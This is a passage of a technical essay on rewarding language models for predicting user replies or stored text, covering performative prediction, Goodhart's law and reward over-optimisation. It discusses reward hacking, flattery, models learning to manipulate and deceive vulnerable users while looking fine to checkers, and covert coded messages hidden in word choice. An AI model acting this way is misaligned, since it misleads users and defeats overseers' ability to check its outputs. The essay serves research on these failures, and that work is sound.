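| Oasst-Pythia | 66.0 | 0.319 |
| FLR | 66.4 | 0.433 |
| Starling-RM | 69.3 | 0.485 |
| FLR with fine-tuned scorer | 71.0 | 0.577 |
| ArmoRM | 76.3 | 0.496 |

ArmoRM, a reward model trained on about a million annotated pairs, was far more accurate than FLR, so the abstract's claim that FLR matches strong reward models is generous. Excluding one dataset that ArmoRM had trained on, FLR averaged 67.5% on the other seven, almost nine points below ArmoRM. Fine-tuning the scorer on 100,000 pieces of written feedback, which GPT-3.5 had reworded to sound like a user, narrowed the gap and gave the best correlation with ratings.

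The likelihood of a single reply, "What are you trying to say?", identified the preferred response in 66.6% of pairs, about as often as all 60 replies together, though it was less good at predicting ratings. Much of FLR's accuracy may therefore come from detecting confusing answers.

Zhang, Chong and colleagues then used FLR for training. They had the policy generate several responses to each of 100,000 prompts, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preference pair for DPO. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate against a version of GPT-4 from 28.72% to 33.17% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as the judge and statistically corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

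Other results were less encouraging. On FLASK, a test in which GPT-4 scores responses on 12 qualities, each out of five, the Llama model's average fell from 3.76 to 3.72 and its conciseness from 3.69 to 3.23. The same training lowered Qwen2-7B-Instruct's AlpacaEval win rate from 29.74% to 28.78%. With the fine-tuned scorer, both models had win rates of about 34%, but the Llama model reached 41.4% when ArmoRM was used to choose the pairs.

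In a published example, the trained Llama model opens its answer about the names of US states with "What a great question!", while the untrained model only calls the topic fascinating. A single example can't show that flattery became more common, but several of the approving replies, such as "I love how you explained that", could reward charm as much as content.

### What real users write back

Users rarely praise an answer. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% gave no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found praise in 1.25% of all user messages in the same collection, while 26.5% repeated a request with some correction or clarification. Many satisfied users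 probably leave without replying, as do some who have given up, and a method based on replies can't distinguish the two groups.

Users' complaints aren't always fair, since people often object when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on about 186,000 responses, labelled by how satisfied the user's next message sounded. They used a language model to find complaints about justified refusals, which changed only 572 labels. Without those changes, the share of test cases in which the smaller of their two reward models preferred a justified refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

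With these corrections, real replies were a useful source of training data. On a test of whether superficial style skews reward models' scores, the larger model scored 69.7%, while eight conventionally trained models scored at most 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0%, below the 95.1% scored by the best of those eight.

Replies can also show what was wrong with an answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the model the original request again, together with the user's later message and an instruction to use it as guidance. They then compare the probability of each token in the original response with and without that message:

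log π(token | request, reply) − log π(token | request)

Both probabilities are also conditioned on the earlier tokens of the response. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and complains. The model assigns the extra words a lower probability when it is given the complaint, so training discourages them. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities for each token are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing.

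Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for containing feedback. The model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on a test of checkable instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains (50.7% and 84.5%) and a slight decline on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. They warn that the method can't distinguish a sincere correction from a user's attempt to train the model into bad behaviour.

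This formula is closely related to the log-likelihood gain. For a model whose probabilities are all consistent, Bayes' rule gives

log [p(response | reply) / p(response)] = log [p(reply | response) / p(reply)]

and the right-hand side is how much the response helps to predict the reply. Taken literally, this would reward the wrong behaviour. A complaint about ignoring the yes-or-no instruction is much more likely after a response that ignored it, so that response would get a high score. The method works because the prompt tells the model to treat the message as guidance, which makes the offending words less probable instead of more.

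Jin and colleagues also use complaints as guidance. They have a model rewrite the answer using the complaint, then train the policy to prefer the rewrite. None of these three methods rewards a policy for making the user's actual reply more likely.

### Rewarding approval

The closest large-scale test of rewarding likely approval used heart reactions instead of written replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked with Meta's AI chatbot, whose users can mark a message with a heart, called a Love Reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart, then added this probability to rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot on real users, each with at least a million prompts:

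| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. The trained versions became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. When one user kept typing gibberish, the most heavily trained version wished them well and said goodbye every time.

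Before this training, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the measured change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But none of those versions had been directly optimised for hearts, so the test couldn't show what a policy would do to get them.

Training on user feedback may lead to worse behavior than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) found that models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Checking a sample of ordinary conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

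### Rewarding predictability

If the reward is the log-likelihood of the user's actual reply, the model gets the same reward for a predictable complaint as for equally predictable thanks.

With a stored text, the policy could reduce only the scorer's error, not the entropy of the text. Here, the response y changes the distribution of replies, p, so the expected reward is

−H(p given y) − KL(p given y ‖ q given y)

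where H is the entropy of the user's replies and q is the scorer's forecast. The policy can now raise its reward by lowering the entropy. If the scorer is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often users send each reply, the second term is zero and the reward measures only how predictable users are.

Suppose a patient asks about a headache. After a thoughtful answer, four replies are equally likely, so a calibrated forecaster has an expected loss of ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Another answer contains little information but ends with "Shall I go on?" There are two possible replies to it, and "yes" has a probability of 0.9, so the expected loss is 0.33 nats. The second answer therefore receives 1.06 nats more reward on average, regardless of how poor its advice is.

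Using the log-likelihood gain doesn't solve this and may make it worse. The subtracted term no longer cancels, because different responses now lead to different replies, and the largest gains come from replies that would otherwise have been very unlikely. If the policy asks the user to reply with the word "pineapple", the probability of that reply could rise from perhaps one in a million to 0.9. The policy then receives a reward of 13.7 nats for each user who complies.

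This argument is theoretical, since none of the experiments above trained a chatbot on this reward. But the policy could learn manipulation without planning it. As it sampled different endings, some would happen to lead to more predictable replies, and training would reinforce those.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

A similar problem arises whenever people act on a forecast. Perdomo and colleagues named it in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which calls a prediction performative if it changes the distribution of the outcome. Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome in this way. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most research on scoring rules relies on this assumption, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

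In Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), a company builds a machine to make accurate predictions, and people begin to worry that it could succeed by making self-fulfilling ones. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) raises the same concern about using language models to predict the future, since their predictions may affect it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work out the incentives mathematically. Let p be the announced prediction and f(p) the true probabilities once people have reacted to it. A prediction is honest if f(p) = p, which makes it a fixed point of f. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

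f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so there are three honest predictions: 10%, 60% and 90%. Applying the logarithmic score to this formula gives the following expected losses:

| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

The score is the same for a 10% and a 90% chance of disaster, because both are equally predictable. The best-scoring prediction is about 97%, which is dishonest and harmful. Slightly exaggerating an honest prediction barely reduces its accuracy but can make the outcome noticeably more predictable, so it usually improves the score.

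*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. Oesterheld and colleagues later prove that when predictions can affect outcomes, every strictly proper scoring rule gives the best score to a dishonest prediction in some situations, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring prediction is almost never honest. For yes-or-no events, they construct scoring rules that keep the best-scoring prediction as close to honest as desired, if there is a known limit on how strongly predictions affect outcomes. They also prove that this is impossible in general with three or more outcomes, and a user's reply has far more than three possible outcomes.

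Alternatively, the forecaster can learn by repeatedly announcing a prediction, observing the outcome, and adjusting the prediction as if that outcome were fixed. Perdomo and colleagues call the prediction this process settles on performatively stable, and with a strictly proper score it is always honest. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. The process favours neither the more predictable outcome nor the better one.

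A forecast can be honest without being useful. The 60% prediction is honest but has the highest loss in the table. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can be well calibrated on outcomes it has influenced and still have the highest possible expected loss.

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, avoids the influence in a different way. A random event occasionally hides its answer before anyone reads it. The system earns a reward for accuracy only on those occasions, so its reward never depends on how people react to an answer. The bank could do the same by withholding its forecast on a few randomly chosen days and scoring only those forecasts. The forecast would then describe what happens when nobody reads it, which may be quite different from what happens after publication.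 A chatbot can't use this method directly, because a user can't reply to a message they haven't seen.

### What fixed text prevents

If the scored text was written before the policy acts, the policy can't change it, much as a hidden forecast can't affect the outcome it predicts. Within a training episode, which here means one output and its reward, asking a yes-or-no question therefore earns nothing unless it helps predict that existing text. For the same reason, ordinary pretraining on recorded conversations doesn't directly reward a model for steering people.

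The scored text must be independent of everything the policy outputs. If the policy writes the first five messages of a conversation and the reward scores the sixth, which the user writes, the policy has influenced that reply even though the reply was written before the reward was computed. The same problem arises if the policy can choose which document is scored or when a conversation ends.

Fixing the reply also removes much of the evidence that made it attractive as a reward. Suppose an old chatbot suggested restarting a router and the user wrote "Thanks, that worked." A new policy answers the same request by suggesting a different cable. Scoring the recorded thanks after the new answer would show only whether the scorer expects thanks at that point, which is close to what FLR measures. It wouldn't show whether the cable would have helped, because the user never saw that suggestion.

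Even when the text is fixed during training, a model can influence the text used to train later models. A popular chatbot affects how people write, and developers may collect that writing for the next round of training. If users have adopted the chatbot's phrases, the new text will be easier for its successor to predict. No single update rewards the policy for causing this, but training could still drift over repeated rounds towards a stable point that nobody chose, like the bank forecast that settles at 90%.

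The fixed text may also be a bad target. Hubinger and colleagues warn that predicting future text accurately could mean predicting what a dangerous AI system would write. A policy with no incentive to steer users during training might still steer them after deployment, for example because the recorded conversations contain flattery or manipulation that worked.

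## How does this fit the general problem of optimising an imperfect measure?

Ending an answer with a yes-or-no question can make the user's reply more predictable without making the answer any better. The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," dates from the 1990s.

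A measure can remain useful after it becomes a target, so the popular version of Goodhart's law is too sweeping. For example, rewarding the likelihood of short mathematical answers more than doubled one model's accuracy. How long a proxy stays useful depends on what kind of error separates it from the goal and on how strongly training optimises it.

### Four kinds of failure

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, credits David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant with describing four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Each resembles a failure of predictive reward, but none matches one exactly.

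- **Regressional.** The proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team chooses players by height alone. With one stored reply per question, a note that happens to anticipate its wording beats an equally good note that doesn't. The match is loose for the dose example, because the stylistic tokens favour the same kind of note every time, which is a bias and not bad luck.
- **Extremal.** Optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal rose together. People's ratings of GPT-2's text rose with its likelihood up to a point and then fell. However, that experiment scored the generated text itself and not a held-out text.
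- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal are correlated, but as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains, the relationship isn't causal, so changing one may not change the other. If clear answers tend to get predictable replies, a policy can add a yes-or-no question and leave the answer as unclear as before. The weak point is the "if", since none of the experiments on user replies tested whether clear answers have this effect.
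- **Adversarial.** Someone games the proxy. A reporter that hides messages for a second AI in its choice of words would be doing this. But training could reinforce such a code by accident, without any agent that understands the measure and works against it.

### When the error is only noise

In the regressional case, let U be the proxy score of a note, V its true value and X the error, so that U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then U has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

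Now generate 100 notes and keep the one with the highest score. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected proxy score is 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. To find how much of that is real, we can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, simplified here for means of zero:

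E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so the winner's expected true value is 1.77 and the other 1.77 is luck. Someone who could see V directly and choose the best note would get 2.51 on average.

| Notes generated | Expected proxy score of the winner | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

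The gap between the columns grows, but the true value keeps rising. Noise of this kind makes the proxy overstate the true value, but it never makes harder optimisation harmful. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments, and they concluded that there must also have been another cause.

If the noise comes from how one doctor happened to word a reply, more replies will reduce it. Scoring each note against four independent replies would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise the winner's true value from 1.77 to 2.24. Adding replies wouldn't help with an error that they all share, such as an outdated dose.

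### Rare outputs with enormous errors

The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policies can earn arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. These policies slightly raise the probability of a very rare, high-reward output. If error in the reward causes the heavy tail, the true value of their outputs may be no higher than before training.

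For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one output in a billion. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains about 15 in average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. With errors above a million, one output in 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. Almost all the policy's outputs are the same as before, so their average true value hardly changes. If the errors were normally distributed with variance 1, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 15²/2 = 112.5 nats.

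*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a harsher conclusion from a similar model. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the highest-scoring options, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

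They checked two openly available reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found little to exploit. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so larger errors could still exist.

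A log-likelihood reward doesn't meet the main assumption of the catastrophic result. A log-likelihood can't exceed zero, so for a given question the gain can't exceed the text's predictive loss without the note. If the scorer gives the correct dose token a probability of 0.05 without the note, no note can gain more than 3.0 nats on that token. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. Changing the formula can weaken this protection. For example, dividing each token's probability by its starting probability favoured the dose over the tone, but it would also let a token with a starting probability of one in a million contribute up to a million to the reward.

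But the reassuring result doesn't apply to this reward either, because the reward's error isn't independent of the true value. In a short note, phrases that predict the doctor's style leave less room for the dose. Kwa and colleagues show how much dependence matters with an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but varies only among mediocre outputs. The highest scores then all go to mediocre outputs, so selecting strongly for high scores doesn't improve quality.

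An upper bound on the reward also doesn't prevent other failures. The average log-likelihood of a policy's own response can't exceed zero, but the small Qwen model rewarded for it still filled its responses with repetition.

### Can any proxy be safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when increasing a proxy reward can never lower the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

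Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot's only choice for each room is to clean it or not. This proxy gives equal scores to some plans that the owner would rank differently, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

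This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, and another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy favours the first policy, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner values the second more, 1.5 to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies includes all small adjustments to the probabilities of some policy in it, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if it is useless because either the proxy or the true reward is constant. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't help. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, an unhackable proxy outside these two cases does exist, but their proof constructs it from the true reward, which a developer doesn't have.

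The theorem assumes a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Text generation with a length limit fits this if the state includes everything written so far. Language models also sample tokens from a probability distribution, which training changes in small steps. However, the theorem assumes that the probabilities in different states can vary independently, which isn't fully possible in a network with a limited number of weights.

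We can show that a likelihood reward is hackable without using the theorem, because a single reversal between two policies is enough. A policy that always writes the note on tone earns more reward than one that always writes the note with the correct dose, but the second policy is more useful to the patient.

The definition of hackability counts every reversal, including ones that training is very unlikely to reach, so training on a hackable proxy doesn't necessarily go wrong. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical one, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking occurs only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

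Under this definition, a model that improves less than the proxy suggests isn't hacking. The likelihood bonus for instruction following would count as hacking if we take quality as the true reward, since quality fell by more than half. There is no sign that training made the story planner's chapters worse, so that case would not count.

### What the stored text leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that leave out something people care about. In its model, the world has several valuable attributes limited by shared resources, and the proxy covers only some of them. An optimiser therefore takes resources from the omitted attributes whenever those resources can improve the attributes the proxy covers.

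As a simplified example, suppose a 90-word medical note covers the diagnosis, the dose and the warning signs that should send the patient back to a doctor. The value of each topic is the natural logarithm of the number of words about it, so the first few words matter most. The stored replies never mention warning signs, so the proxy counts only the diagnosis and the dose.

| Words on diagnosis, dose and warning signs | Proxy | True value |
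|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 50 | 5.99 | 9.90 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 6.80 | 10.20 |
| 40, 40, 10 | 7.38 | 9.68 |
| 44, 44, 2 | 7.57 | 8.26 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because the original note has too many words on warning signs. After the second row, every gain in the proxy lowers the true value. If no words about warning signs remained, the logarithm would fall to minus infinity.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is unavoidable under certain conditions. Increasing any attribute must eventually become impossible or not worth the loss in the others, as happens with diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low, and the optimiser must reach the proxy's maximum. The true value can then end up below any level you choose.

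A likelihood reward meets some of these conditions. It gives no credit for advice that the stored text doesn't reflect, and under a length limit, more text on one topic leaves less room for others. Without a limit, the policy could say more about the dose and still keep the warning signs. Real training also stops well before the maximum, and leaving a topic out of a note usually does limited harm. The effect should therefore have the same direction here, but the loss should not be unlimited. Omission also doesn't explain every failure, since the stored reply does include the dose but the reward gives it too little weight.

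They consider two remedies. If the optimiser can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. If it can't, people can change the proxy regularly so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. Regular changes guarantee improvement only if the optimiser wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

### How quality fell in experiments with learned judges

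Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of over-optimisation in 2022, using language models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting human judgements at every stage was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models.

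They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the following curves fitted the score from the large model:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets the initial improvement and β the later decline, but their values differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for instance, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 responses.

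Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data delayed or reduced the decline. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but over-optimised no more than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the policy moves away from the kind of responses the reward model was trained on.

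Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed rewards, so they can't explain the decline if the error is also independent of quality. Their best guess is that the two are related, since outputs with large errors may also have features that people dislike.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences in place of human ones. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require a separate reward model, but these methods still learn from a limited set of preferences.

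### Spending expert judgements on the proxy

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) use a small number of expert judgements to keep a proxy in check. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. A copy of each model graded that model's outputs, and a stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert.

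Training against the weak grader raised the expert's scores at first, then lowered them within a few hundred steps. Even with expert checks to pick the best stopping point, this training achieved only 8% of the improvement that Qwen got from training directly on the expert's scores, and 39% for Haiku.

In one method, the experimenters gave the grader a rubric based on ten of the expert's assessments. For Qwen, they generated 20 candidate rubrics, compared the resulting grades with the expert's on 800 outputs and combined the best three. Every 50 training steps, they asked the expert to grade another 100 outputs. If the average grade had fallen significantly, they stopped training and updated the rubric. Most of the expert's work therefore went into choosing among proxies and watching for over-optimisation.

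This achieved up to 35% of the possible improvement for Qwen, with about 50 times fewer expert judgements than direct training. For Haiku, it did no better than the original grader. Later rubrics also helped little, perhaps because training had already taught the policy to exploit the grader's judgement in ways that a new prompt couldn't correct.

Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's written assessments worked better. It achieved about 80% of the improvement for Qwen with up to 20 times fewer judgements, and all of it for Haiku with 10 times fewer. A Qwen grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores was much easier to exploit, and quality began to fall within 200 steps of every update.

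The agreement between the grader and the expert also shrank during training, and the expert's scores sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. A correlation measured before training, like the one between perplexity and readers' preferences for story plans, is therefore useful for choosing a proxy but doesn't show how long the proxy will stay useful during training. The study covers only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and its expert is a language model, which is probably more consistent than a group of people would be.

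### What is different about real text

A reward model is trained on a limited set of judgements and must extrapolate to outputs unlike those it has seen. A held-out text doesn't have this weakness. However strange the policy's notes become, the doctor's reply stays the same, and a note gets a higher reward only if the scorer gives that reply a higher probability. The errors therefore lie mainly in the scorer and in how well the text represents helpfulness.

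The scorer is a learned model, and its predictions may be unreliable after a list of keywords or a garbled note. A second scorer from a different model family provides an easy test. If the reward rises under the first scorer but not the second, the policy has probably found a quirk of the first. The policy may also memorise the stored replies during training, which Gao and colleagues would count as overfitting, a special case of Goodhart's law. Testing on new replies would reveal this. Neither test needs a human rater, which is an advantage over a learned judge.

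But both tests show only that the notes help predict what doctors write. If most doctors write an outdated dose, the second scorer will also give it a high probability and new replies will contain it, so only someone who knows the right dose can find the error.

None of these studies measured an over-optimisation curve for a held-out-text reward, which would show how human-judged quality changes as d increases. Gurung and Lapata had people compare chapters from before and after training, which gives only the two ends of such a curve. Tang and colleagues saw accuracy on training problems dip late in one run, but they used an answer checker and short answers. The formulas found for learned judges may not apply, since a likelihood reward has an upper limit and the scored text doesn't change. Even with that limit, quality may not level off, because a policy could keep trading useful advice for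 small gains in prediction until it reaches the limit.

### Early stopping, KL limits and other remedies

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, but the reward can't show when to stop, because it usually keeps rising after quality starts to fall. Developers also can't rely on a fixed number of steps, since Ye and Benton found that the turning point varied a lot between runs. Developers can stop when accuracy falls if the questions have checkable answers, but they need someone to judge the outputs on open-ended tasks.

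A KL penalty seems to have much the same effect as stopping training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy but didn't improve quality at any given distance from it. They warn that this result may depend on other training settings.

KL divergence also measures how much the policy has changed, not whether the change is harmful. For example, if a reporter encodes information by choosing among 16 equally likely wordings, the code adds 2.77 nats of divergence and can earn up to 2.77 nats of reward. With any penalty coefficient below 1, the code could still earn more reward than the penalty removes, and Gurung and Lapata's coefficient was one millionth. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would probably also prevent most useful learning.

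Mixing rewards helps if their errors differ. In the example with 100 notes, averaging two proxies with independent errors raises the winner's expected true value from 1.77 to 2.05. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to 1.90, and identical errors give no improvement. A preference model could reward warning signs that the stored replies omit, while the stored replies could expose a confident error that raters miss.

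A language-model judge may be a poor addition to a reward based on the likelihood of the policy's own output, because both may favour predictable text. In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang and colleagues estimated how perplexity affects the relevance scores of six search models on three document collections. Lower perplexity led to significantly higher scores in 10 of the 18 combinations and significantly lower scores in none. The effects were mostly small, and search models aren't the same as judges, but it would be worth testing a judge for this bias before adding it to the reward.

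Of these remedies, only periodic human checks can reveal where the text is a poor stand-in for helpfulness. They work best if people can also change the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, optimising a proxy repaired with feedback can't produce a policy worse than the reference policy. With a likelihood reward, developers could replace outdated replies, try another scorer or reweight tokens. They could then compare each candidate reward with expert judgements of the policy's latest outputs, as Ye and Benton did to choose among rubrics.

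The number of judgements needed depends on what the checks have to detect. Ye and Benton used 100 judgements to look for a fall in quality, but needed around a thousand to measure the correlation between a proxy and the expert cleanly. With 100 paired comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about five percentage points. A check of that size would catch a collapse into repetition, but it could easily miss a drop in win rate from 60% to 55% and would probably miss a wrong dose that appears in one answer out of 200.
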